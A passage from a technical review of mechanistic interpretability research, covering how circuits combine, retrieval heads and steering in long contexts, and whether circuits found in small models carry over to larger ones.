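To find a circuit, the team gave each unit in the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks a switch, and trained the switches to minimise:

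> penalty = mismatch with the full model's output + λ · number of units kept

The switches can be partly on at first, but the method gradually forces each one fully on or off. A unit that is off takes its average value over examples of the same operation. Five searches for one of the circuits, with different random seeds, returned exactly the same units. However, setting the units that are off to zero instead of their averages gave noticeably different circuits.

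Each of the ten circuits closely matched the full model on its own operation. Most pairs of circuits shared 20–30% of their combined units. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting shared more (36–42%) but performed worse than most circuits on other operations, so overlap was a poor predictor of whether one circuit could perform another's operation.

Transfer between operations was often one-way. The repeat circuit copied strings correctly 90% of the time, but the copy circuit could not repeat them. On the swap task, the copy circuit's agreement with the full model was 0.64 over the whole output, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.01 on the symbols where copying and swapping give different results. The circuit was still just copying, which was not apparent from the score for the whole output.

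The team then joined pairs of circuits by keeping every unit in either one. This table gives the accuracy of some of these unions.

| Circuits joined | Operation tested | First alone | Second alone | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat and reverse | Echo | 6% | 0% | 78% |
| Swap and reverse | Shift | 7% | 0% | 33% |
| Swap and repeat | Reverse | 27% | 12% | 56% |
| Swap and repeat | Repeat | 0% | 86% | 0% |
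| Reverse and echo | Echo | 0% | 93% | 6% |

Mondorf and colleagues see the gains as a sign that the model is modular, meaning it has reusable parts. But nobody would have predicted the gains from what the separate circuits do, because repeating a string and then reversing it does not echo its last symbol. The researchers suggest that adding the second circuit's units shifts the first circuit's activity towards a pattern associated with a third operation.

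The losses are more worrying for control. The union of swap and repeat contains every unit of the repeat circuit, but it could not repeat any of the test strings. This may be partly because the units outside the union took their average values from swapping, the first circuit's operation. The reported tests also covered only one operation at a time, so they do not show whether two circuits together explain how the model carries out one operation after another.

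### Building a speech transcriber from circuits

In *CircuitTree*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) combined many more circuits in HuBERT, a model that processes speech. They started with 39 circuits, each detecting whether a syllable contains a particular vowel or consonant.

Simply joining the circuits worked badly for two reasons. Some circuits kept 2–3% of the model's weights and others 15–20%, so the larger circuit dominated. A weight that helped one circuit could also harm another. Wei and colleagues rescaled the circuits to balance their sizes, then merged them one block of weights at a time. They accepted a merge only if every circuit's F1 score, which accounts for both missed sounds and false alarms, stayed within 0.02 of its original value.

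They merged circuits in pairs, then merged the pairs into groups of four, and so on. The resulting tree records which weights each group can share. If a merge fails in a larger group, the smaller groups keep the weights they already share. With this method, the 15 vowel circuits together identified the right vowel 81.8% of the time, compared with 82.3% when they ran separately.

The final test was to transcribe syllables of one consonant and one vowel. Another circuit decided whether the consonant or the vowel came first, and the merged circuits identified the two sounds. The system got 64.8% of syllables right, compared with 66.0% for the unmerged circuits. Wei and colleagues point out that earlier work had mostly measured whether combined circuits could still do their original tasks. Their own test used a new task, for which they had optimised neither the individual circuits nor the merging.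 Mondorf and colleagues' unions had also gained abilities, but only for operations that the full model had learned in training.

The result shows that many circuits can share weights with little loss. It is weaker evidence about how a model chains operations, because the system combines the two predicted sounds outside the network, by putting them into a consonant–vowel or vowel–consonant template. No circuit has to use another circuit's internal result, the way the second step of a reasoning problem uses the result of the first.

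### Replacing the middle step in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues studied a two-step problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a deployed model. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The attribution graph for this prompt showed a path from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" together to Austin. It also showed a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

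The researchers first suppressed one group of features at a time. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital but hardly affected the Texas features.

They then replaced the middle step. They ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to identify the features for California. On the original Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", so the second step had used California even though the prompt still named Dallas. Replacing Texas with places that are not US states sometimes required stronger activation.

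The new answer is better evidence than the changes in other features, because the method holds activity fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects on features before that layer match the graph automatically. The researchers found these features on two-step prompts, so the experiment does not show whether circuits found on separate one-step prompts would have predicted the result.

### Reading and replacing intermediate concepts with the Jacobian lens

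In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published a way to find intermediate concepts without building an attribution graph for each prompt. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical term for a table of slopes. For each layer ℓ, they calculate:

> J = average of ∂(final state) / ∂(state at layer ℓ)

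The state is the residual stream, and the slope measures how a tiny change to it at layer ℓ would affect its final value at the same token or a later one. The researchers average the slopes over 1,000 varied prompts to get J. Combining J with the model's output matrix gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary, representing activity that, across many contexts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later.

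Applying the lens to the model's activity gives a ranked list of words. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activity contained. When they swapped the two amounts without changing the rest of the activity, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

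On 50 two-step questions, replacing the middle concept with a random alternative of the same kind changed the answer to match in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The model seems to have used the concept to work out the answer, because swapping the concept worked in earlier layers than swapping the answer did. This is evidence against the possibility that the "ant" direction already contains some "6", in which case the swap could be inserting the answer directly.

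Typically about 25 of these verbalisable concepts are active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity. To test how much they matter, Gurnee and colleagues built representations of the middle concepts by another method and divided each one into a part that the lens directions could express and a remainder. Swapping the first part produced the new answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the remainder from changing the verbalisable part. Removing the ten strongest lens directions at each token, over a wide enough range of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions.

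The lens finds only concepts that match a single token, and Barez and colleagues note that its output is noisy in early layers. In October 2026, Anthropic reported preliminary results from an improved version that detects intermediate steps more reliably.

### A test for composition

An engineer who has circuits for separate steps can test whether they still explain a combined task.

1. Find the circuit for each step separately, and identify the activity that should carry the first step's result to the second.
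2. Before running the combined task, predict the new answer if that result changes, and which other steps should stay the same.
3. Intervene on one step. Check the other steps as well as the answer.
4. Repeat on many prompts, with random interventions for comparison. Then intervene on two steps together and check whether the combined effect matches the prediction.

Gurnee and colleagues' experiments come close to the first three steps, because they derived the lens from general text instead of from the questions they tested. They also tried the same swap across different second steps. Replacing France with China changed the answers about the country's capital, language and continent, as predicted. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps gave the predicted answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Failures were most common where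 the original concept was only weakly present in the lens, as with numbers.

A prediction can fail because the model skips the middle step. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for intermediate results in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 with the logit lens, a simpler predecessor of the Jacobian lens. When the model translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the English opposite appeared partway through. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director did not appear, even when its answer was correct. Adding 10 and then doubling also left different traces from adding 100 and then doubling. Patching generally had more effect on examples where the middle step was visible. Editing the director's identity might therefore not change the birth year the model gives.

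*Layer-Order Inversion* reports that such direct routes matter more in weaker models and on harder questions, so a circuit that passes on easy questions may fail on hard ones. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes a study in which removing direct shortcuts reduced performance by nearly a factor of three.

The circuit for a step may also work only when the step occurs alone. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an 8-layer transformer on artificial facts and on two-step chains built from some of them. The model learned all the facts and could complete new chains if the second fact had served as a second step in training, but it stayed near chance if that fact had appeared only on its own.

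The lower layers represented the intermediate result correctly, but the upper layers had never learned to look up the second fact from it. When the task needed a single fact, the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers only had to convert it into an output. A circuit found on single facts could therefore be perfectly faithful and still fail as the second step. Zhang and colleagues greatly improved performance by training the upper layers to look up facts from internal results. A model trained on ordinary text may have less of this problem, because its training data combines many facts in more varied ways.

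An intervention that seems harmless alone can also do damage when combined with another. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, ablated two groups of attention heads in Pythia 1B on the indirect object task. Removing heads that attend to the right name raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, and removing heads that attend to the wrong name lowered it by 33. These effects add up to a fall of 26 points, but removing both groups lowered accuracy by 53, and on average the model then preferred the wrong name. Xu also reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on 57% of prompts, far below the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues measured, so the two set-ups may differ in important ways.

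Even a successful swap may change only some of the ways a model uses a concept. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was answering questions about a Spanish passage, the model said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. An engineer who checked only the model's answers about the language would wrongly conclude that the edit controlled which language it wrote in.

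Removing the strongest lens directions harmed Sonnet 4.5's performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. The researchers' explanation is that the text holds intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to keep in its internal activity. For an assistant that reasons in text, an engineer would need to run the composition test both with and without written reasoning.

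## Testing the circuit in long contexts

Most of the circuits described so far came from prompts of a sentence or two, but an assistant that writes out its reasoning may produce thousands of tokens, often after reading a document many times longer. Someone who has identified a refusal circuit needs to know whether it still works when the harmful request is in the middle of a long document, and whether an intervention still has the intended effect at the end of a long answer.

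### Why circuit studies use short prompts

A longer prompt has more positions to patch. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, so patching each head separately at every position of a 15-token sentence takes about 15,000 runs. A 100,000-token document would take over 100 million runs, each far slower. Patching also usually requires two prompts whose tokens line up, which is hard to achieve with long documents.

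Attention weights become unmanageable in long contexts because each head has a weight from every token to every earlier one, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of weights. At 100,000 tokens, each head has about 5 billion weights, and storing them for every head in Llama 3.1 8B takes roughly 10 terabytes at two bytes per weight. *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García et al., 2025) also puts the memory needs of traditional methods in the terabytes beyond this length. It proposes a more efficient method based on sparse attention, which skips most pairs of tokens.

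Long answers are also hard to explain, because each token is a separate prediction and a circuit usually explains only one. In 2025, Anthropic reported that it took a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits its method found, even for prompts of only tens of words.

There is therefore little evidence on whether a circuit found on short prompts still works when the relevant text is far away and thousands of irrelevant tokens can draw attention away from it. Position can matter even in short prompts, as it did for the entity-binding circuits when the relevant box moved from first to last. The open questions for mechanistic research listed in *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) include how models use information about position and which of their parts cause failures on long inputs.

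### Retrieval heads

Most circuit-level work on long inputs concerns retrieval heads, which are attention heads that copy information from earlier text into the answer. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) identified these heads with a needle-in-a-haystack test. They inserted a sentence (the needle) into a long, unrelated document (the haystack) and asked a question that only this sentence answers. In one test, the needle was that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

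A head copies a needle token if it puts its highest attention weight on that token just as the model writes the same token. The head's score on one test is:

> retrieval score = needle tokens that the head copied / all tokens in the needle

Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with documents of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten depths. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. In models from four families, about 3–6% of heads qualified.

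The team then masked, or ablated, these heads. In a version of Llama 2 7B trained to read 80,000 tokens, accuracy on the needle test was 63.6% with the top 20 retrieval heads masked and 94.7% with 20 random heads masked. Without the retrieval heads, the model still wrote fluently but made up answers such as "go to the beach".

The same heads seem to work at different context lengths. The original Llama 2 7B was not trained on long documents, yet its heads' retrieval scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those in the 80,000-token version. In that version, 12 heads copied at least one token in every context the team tried. The others were active only for certain content, with some copying the words about the sandwich and others the words about the park.

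### Different heads for different tokens

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, studied this variation by recording which heads were copying from the needle at each token of the answer. The needle was a random string of characters described as a "magic word", so no model could have memorised it.

In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 13 heads were active per step, but 238 of the 1,024 heads were active in at least one step. The team compared the active heads with a fixed list of the 20 heads with the highest average scores. The overlap (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.35. The sets of heads active at two successive tokens had an overlap of only 0.28. In the other four models, which had 3 to 13 billion parameters, overlap with the fixed list ranged from 0.18 to 0.46.

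When Lin and colleagues lengthened the fixed list to 100 heads, its overlap with the active heads fell to 0.12. With 13 heads active on average, the average overlap could not have exceeded about 0.13 even if the list had contained every active head. The list therefore contained nearly all of them, and the same is true of the other four models. So the active heads change from token to token, but they mostly come from a pool of moderate size. This seems to contradict the paper's conclusion that even a broad list leaves most of the pattern uncovered.

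Lin and colleagues also masked the active heads. For each token, they ran the model once to find which heads were copying, then masked those heads and generated the token again. In Llama 3.1 8B, this made the model fail at nearly every document length and needle position. Masking the same average number of heads from the fixed list caused failures in only some of these conditions. In 5,000-token documents, accuracy fell from 100% to zero as the number of masked active heads rose to 20, even though several heads from the fixed list became active in response.

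The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. The step-by-step method chooses heads after observing which token they helped to copy, and it can mask more heads at steps where more are active. The accuracy measure is also strict, since one wrong character in the random string counts as complete failure. But the pattern also appeared in HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts from a text. There, the team identified heads by the share of their attention that went to the supporting facts.

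An engineer might want to stop an assistant from repeating a confidential passage in its instructions. If the engineer disables a fixed list of 20 heads, other heads may still copy part of the passage into the output. When Wu and colleagues removed only some retrieval heads, the model showed this kind of partial recall, mentioning the sandwich but not the park. Disabling 100 heads would cover most of the active ones, but that is a tenth of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Wu and colleagues also found that models rely on retrieval heads to refer back to the question and to their own earlier steps, so disabling that many would probably damage reasoning too.

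Choosing the heads separately for each token would be more precise, but Lin and colleagues' method requires running the model twice per token and knowing where the protected passage is. They also trained a small network to predict the active heads from the model's final state, and it did fairly well (F1 scores of 0.80–0.86). However, it predicted the heads for the same step, after they had already acted, and an intervention would need the prediction earlier. The final state also correlated strongly with the heads active one or two tokens later, so earlier prediction may be possible, but Lin and colleagues did not train a network to do it.

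The practical benefit of tracking individual steps varied by model. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues used five heads to choose which parts of a HotpotQA text the model could attend to. Llama 3.1 8B achieved an F1 score of 0.56 with heads predicted at each step, compared with 0.51 with five fixed heads. The gain was 0.02 or less in three other models, and in Llama 3.2 3B the fixed heads did better (0.54 against 0.50). The researchers suggest that each head in this smaller model may have to perform several functions.

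### Using retrieval heads to improve a model

Other researchers have used fixed lists of retrieval heads to make models better at handling long inputs. Ma and Okazaki (2026) introduced RetMask in *From Interpretability to Performance*. They generate one answer to a prompt with the normal model and another with its retrieval heads masked, then train the model to prefer the normal answer. They tested the trained models on HELMET, a benchmark of long-context tasks such as summarising documents and citing sources.

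| Model | Gain at 8K tokens | Gain at longest input | Original score at longest input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2.11 | 2.28 (128K) | 46.40 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.57 | 0.89 (128K) | 44.73 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 1.78 | 0.59 (64K) | 25.00 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 0.16 | 0.47 (64K) | 35.07 |

Most of these gains are small, and not all the improvement depends on retrieval heads. When random heads were masked instead, Llama's score at 128K still rose by 0.64 points, and Qwen's was slightly higher than with RetMask. Llama gained most clearly on tasks that require finding particular passages. At 128K, its score for citing sources rose from 3.09 to 5.25, and its score for ranking passages rose from 13.73 to 18.16.

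Ma and Okazaki found larger gains in models whose retrieval was concentrated in fewer heads, although four models are too few to establish the relationship. When retrieval is spread across more heads, the remaining heads can compensate for the masked ones, so the two answers differ less and provide a weaker training signal. That compensation would also make retrieval harder to switch off.

RetMask is good evidence that a finding from shorter inputs can be useful on longer ones. Ma and Okazaki identified the heads in documents of up to 5,000 tokens and trained on prompts that averaged 64 tokens, yet Llama improved at 128K tokens. But RetMask only needs masking the heads to make answers worse, so it can miss some of the heads that copy. An intervention to block copying would need to find all of them.

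*DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) intervenes while the model is writing, without any training. It first examines a task in which Qwen3 8B had to follow a path through a long list of links. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, the model's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the retrieval heads still ranked the right link among the top 5%, but the attention they gave it fell sharply.

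DySCO tries to strengthen that signal before the model writes each token:

1. Run the model far enough to read the attention of its retrieval heads, and average their weights.
2. Select the earlier tokens that receive most of this attention.
3. Add log β to the attention score of every selected token, in every head, and run the model in full.

With β = 2, each selected token's weight doubles relative to the unselected ones. The researchers used values of 2 or 2.5.

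The tests covered Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. At 128K tokens, Qwen3 8B gained 3.5 points on finding a particular conversation among similar ones, 6.7 on LongBench v2 (a set of realistic reasoning tasks) and 3.5 on checking claims about whole books when it wrote out its reasoning. The gains were less consistent when the models answered recall questions directly. Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 46% to 52%, but Qwen3 32B's average over four tasks rose only from 50.8 to 51.0.

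In Qwen3 8B at 64K tokens, DySCO raised the LongBench v2 score from 43.4 to 51.2. Selecting the tokens with random heads instead of retrieval heads gave 47.0, so nearly half of the gain did not require retrieval heads. Choosing the tokens once and keeping them for the whole answer gave 47.5. DySCO also slowed generation by a factor of about 1.7.

DySCO updates the tokens at each step but reads them from a fixed set of heads, which the same researchers had identified in earlier work on a single question-answering dataset. A few heads can indicate where the relevant text is without doing all of the copying, so using a fixed set doesn't necessarily conflict with Lin and colleagues' results. A fixed set may therefore be more useful for monitoring or redirecting attention than for blocking retrieval.

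### Whether steering fades or builds up

Steering usually adds the same vector at every token. The vector alters the stored activity that later tokens attend to, so its effect could build up as the text grows. The effect could also fade if the conversation pushes the model toward different behaviour.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested this in 20-turn conversations with Qwen3 8B. They tried to make the model include each of five concepts in its replies, and chose each method's settings on the first turn. A reply counted as a success if another language model judged it fluent and about the concept.

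| Method | First turn | Last turn |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' new steering method | 93% | 80% |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 91% | 71% |
| Linear-AcT, which rescales and shifts activity | 52% | 37% |
| Adding a simple difference between averages | 36% | 10% |

The new method, the best steering method in this experiment, removes parts of the steering vector that also vary with other concepts. By the last turn, 98% of its replies expressed the concept, up from 95%, so its lower success rate came from the text becoming less fluent. Replies steered with the simple difference method fell into repetitive loops. With a system prompt, the replies stayed fluent but drifted away from the concept.

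The results cover only one model and five concepts. They also do not separate the effect of the number of turns from that of conversation length, since 20 turns with replies of up to 300 tokens can add 6,000 tokens.

Steering every token may be unnecessary. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that steering briefly at the start, often at a single token, kept much of the effect of continuous steering and did less damage to general abilities. The paper does not establish whether the effect persists in the model's internal state or in the text the model has already written.

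The effect of steering does not seem to become independent of the vector quickly within a single run. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. In all 14 cases, the effect on the task disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network. This does not contradict the result on brief steering, where the vector stays in place until the model has written at least one token.

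Steering only at intervals can also work over a long chain of reasoning. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) steered models only at paragraph breaks, adding a vector that discourages them from rechecking their work. In Qwen3 1.7B, this shortened answers to school mathematics problems by 45.8% and reduced accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3–7 points at every model size tested. With the vector at full strength, the smallest model also switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at hard problems. The fixed vector discouraged useful checks as well as unnecessary ones.

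How well steering works also depends on the type of output. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) found that steering grammatical tense and aspect usually made text only slightly less natural. But results were less stable when the model had to repeat text, and steering aspect caused quality to collapse when a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote freely.

Carrying an effect into a new conversation is harder. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) describes storing the change that an earlier conversation made to a model's activations and adding it back later. When the earlier conversation is still in the prompt, attention can use it differently for each question. A stored vector is a fixed average, so it preserves only the part of the effect that is common to all later questions. A general change of manner might survive averaging better than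 a rule about one kind of request.

### Varying length, position and turns separately

An engineer could test a refusal intervention by placing the same harmful request in many long inputs and changing one property at a time.

| Property to vary | How to vary it | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Input length | Add unrelated text before the request | Distance from the request to the answer |
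| Position | Move the request to ten different depths | Total length |
| Number of turns | Divide the same text into 1, 5 or 20 turns | Wording, total length and position |
| Output length | Check behaviour after 1, 100 and 1,000 tokens | Input |

Each condition needs a run without the intervention, because the model may detect the request less reliably as the input grows. The engineer should also disable the same number of randomly chosen heads for comparison, and repeat the search for important heads at several input lengths and points in the answer. If the same heads remain important but attend less to the request, strengthening their attention may help. If different heads become important, the engineer needs to intervene on a larger set of heads or on a set that changes during the answer.

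For steering, the engineer can compare adding the vector at every token with adding it only at the start. They can then give the text generated so far to an unmodified copy of the model to test whether the text alone sustains the effect. If the copy reverts to its usual behaviour, the effect depends on the altered activations, and the deployed system would lose it whenever it cleared them and reprocessed the conversation from text.

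## Moving from a small model to a larger or different one

An engineer who has found a refusal circuit in a small open model can't locate it in a larger assistant by looking up the same head numbers. Any head in a layer could have learned a given function during training, so there is no particular reason to expect the seventh head in layer 9 to do the same thing in both models. A description of what the heads do might still apply to the larger model, and the engineer could use it to search for their counterparts.

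### What "the same circuit" could mean

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which components of two models might correspond.

- **Function:** they do the same job. For example, both models have heads that copy a name to the output.
- **Position:** they sit at a similar depth, such as halfway through the layers.
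- **Development:** they appear at a similar point in training, such as after 2 billion tokens.
- **Relation:** they interact with other components in the same way. In both models, for instance, an induction head might rely on an earlier head that attends to the previous token.
- **Configuration:** they have a similar geometry. The weights of all previous-token heads, for example, might lie in one region of the space of possible weights.

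Trott considers only the match in function necessary, but the other matches make it more plausible that two circuits are the same. Induction heads match on the first four. Their function is also closely tied to what language models are trained to do, predict the next token from earlier ones. Trott expects such mechanisms to recur more reliably than those defined by human concepts. By that reasoning, a mechanism for refusal is less likely to recur across models than one for copying.

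Trott studied where and when heads that attend to the previous token form in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, using nine versions of each size that differed only in their random seed. In all four sizes, the heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their location varied more, even between versions of the same size. In the smallest model, they tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed.

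Trott deliberately chose an easy case, with a simple job and nearly identical models, and measured only where the heads attended, not whether they affected the output.

### The same algorithm across Pythia sizes

The most encouraging evidence on whether circuit findings carry over to larger models comes from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They used EAP-IG to find circuits in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points over 300 billion tokens of training. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than, subject-verb agreement and choosing a pronoun to match a name.

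The types of head used for IOI and Greater-Than appeared at similar times in models of different sizes. Most models' induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens, and Name Mover Heads formed between 2 and 8 billion. But individual heads did not keep the same function. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a Name Mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. Another head, which supports Greater-Than by raising the score of the next item in a sequence, lost this function late in training just as a different head gained it. The model's performance stayed stable during these changes.

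To find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, the team divided the IOI circuit into three steps. Heads that detect the repeated name inform the S-Inhibition Heads, which redirect the Name Movers, which help to set the output. For each step, the team calculated:

> importance = effect of ablating the step's heads / effect of ablating everything that could influence the same target

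The target is whatever the step acts on, such as the Name Movers. The team calculated these scores at many checkpoints in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. They did not shift dramatically when heads changed function.

Some details varied between models. The smallest of these models did the task without Duplicate Token Heads, which the others used. Larger models also tended to have more components in their circuits, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9.

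Both GPT-2 small and Pythia have heads that lower the score of a name already in the text. In GPT-2 small these heads lower the right name's score, whereas in Pythia they mostly lower the wrong name's score. Disabling them could therefore help GPT-2 small and harm Pythia.

Tigges and colleagues studied a single model family, whose members share a design and training data, and tasks that even small models can do. They think harder tasks, which allow a wider choice of algorithms, may well show different trends. Their measure also tests only whether the known algorithm is still important. With a score of 50%, half of the effect could come from unexplained components, and a larger model could have added a second way to compute the answer.

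### A repair in GPT-2 medium

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, used the circuit from GPT-2 small to predict the effect of an intervention in GPT-2 medium, the next size up. They first repeated the patching experiments in the larger model and found all the main types of head that Wang and colleagues had described. The most important head was a negative one that attended to the second mention of the giver and lowered that name's score, whereas the corresponding heads in GPT-2 small attend to all the names.

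They then studied a task in which the model reads about three coloured objects and has to name the colour of one. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. The circuits for this task and IOI shared 25 of their 32 most important heads. But on the colour task, the S-Inhibition Heads attended to all the colours, including the right one, so they gave the Name Movers no useful signal.

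The IOI circuit implied that the Name Movers would attend less to the wrong colours if three S-Inhibition Heads and the negative head attended only to those colours. Merullo and colleagues tested this by forcing these four heads to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours.

| Heads redirected | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative head only | 78.1% |
| Three S-Inhibition Heads only | 81.5% |
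| All four | 93.7% |

The full intervention introduced no new mistakes. The negative head's result is not surprising, because this head lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The S-Inhibition result is better evidence that the mechanism carried over, because much of the effect came through other heads. As predicted, the Name Movers paid less attention to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the output roughly tripled.

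No one could deploy this repair, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong to intervene on the heads, and someone who knows that already knows the answer. They also had to locate the heads in GPT-2 medium by patching. They knew from the small model's circuit what kinds of head to look for and how those heads would affect one another, which is probably the most an engineer could hope to bring to a new model.

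### A 70-billion-parameter model

GPT-2 medium is still tiny. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum et al., 2023) used circuit methods to study how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. Venkatesh describes the evidence as mixed because the standard methods worked at this size, but the researchers only partly understood what the components they found represented.

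One type of head does seem to recur despite the large difference in size. On the colour task, Merullo and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 medium that gather information from the question at the last token, and named them after heads in Chinchilla, which they resemble only in function. When the researchers stopped these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what guessing among three colours would give. Later work used attribution graphs to trace circuits directly in a deployed model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but did not test whether a smaller model's circuits carried over.

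### Grouped-query attention and concentrated circuits

If larger models spread each behaviour over more components, circuits would be harder to find and harder to disable completely. Venkatesh argues that a model's attention design matters more than its size. The comparison of Pythia and Qwen2.5 on IOI described earlier comes from this study, which covered three tasks.

Pythia's heads share nothing, while Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention. Each of its query heads computes only a query, which the model compares with the keys to determine where the head attends. Several query heads share the keys and values from one key–value head:

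> heads affected by ablating one key–value head = query heads / key–value heads

Each layer of Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads and 4 key–value heads, so ablating one key–value head disrupts seven query heads at once.

Venkatesh ablated heads from most to least damaging until a model had lost 80% of its performance. The table shows how many heads this took. The last column uses only facts that all three models in a family knew.

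| Model | IOI | Copying a repeated sequence | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | Could not do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(For facts in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the paper's table gives one head but its text gives eight.)

Venkatesh infers that large deployed models, many of which use grouped-query attention or something similar, may be easier to analyse than researchers assume. The difference between the Qwen and Pythia families is large, but their training also differs, so attention design may not be the cause. The prompts for the factual task differed too, with Qwen receiving questions and answers and Pythia receiving plain sentences to complete. Separating these causes would require two models trained identically except for their attention design.

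The choice of facts also mattered. When Venkatesh tested each model on all the facts it knew, Pythia-6.9B lost 80% of its accuracy after four ablations. It took 93 when the test used only facts that every model in its family knew. This difference is much larger than the one between Pythia and Qwen on IOI.

A more serious problem is that a head can be essential without being part of a mechanism for the task. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical heads for IOI and for facts were in the first attention layer. Every later layer builds on this layer's output, so ablating a head there might damage the model's basic representation of the text, and the model would then fail at almost any task. As a control, Venkatesh ablated a random head in a middle layer, which did no harm, but that is a poor comparison for a first-layer head. Ablating other first-layer heads and measuring how well the model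 still predicts ordinary text would be more informative. Calculating a specificity gap would also help.

After the ablation, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one, rather than giving the two similar probabilities. General damage could still explain this result. The wrong name occurs twice in each prompt and the right one only once, and a badly damaged model might simply predict the more frequent name.

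The models also had only a weak preference for the right name to begin with. Their average logit differences ranged from 0.29 to 1.37, compared with the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small. These IOI results may therefore be weak evidence of how the models behave when they strongly prefer the right name.

### Comparing numbers in three model families

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) looked for the same mechanism in six models from three families. They used questions like "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", and every model answered at least 98% correctly. For each question, they made a second version with the two numbers swapped, which reverses the answer. They then patched each attention head separately at the last token and scored how far this restored the model's preference for the original answer, with 1 meaning full restoration.

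| Model | Highest-scoring head | Second-highest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.08 | 0.07 |

In the Qwen models, the researchers concluded that one or two heads write the answer into the residual stream. When they projected the stream onto the two directions in which it varied most, "yes" and "no" prompts overlapped before the layer containing these heads and separated clearly after it. In Qwen2.5-3B, adding the main direction of either head's output also shifted the model's answer steadily and often reversed it.

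In Llama and Gemma, the prompts had separated before the layer with the highest-scoring head, so that head seemed to pass on or amplify an existing signal. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that these models spread the comparison over many heads.

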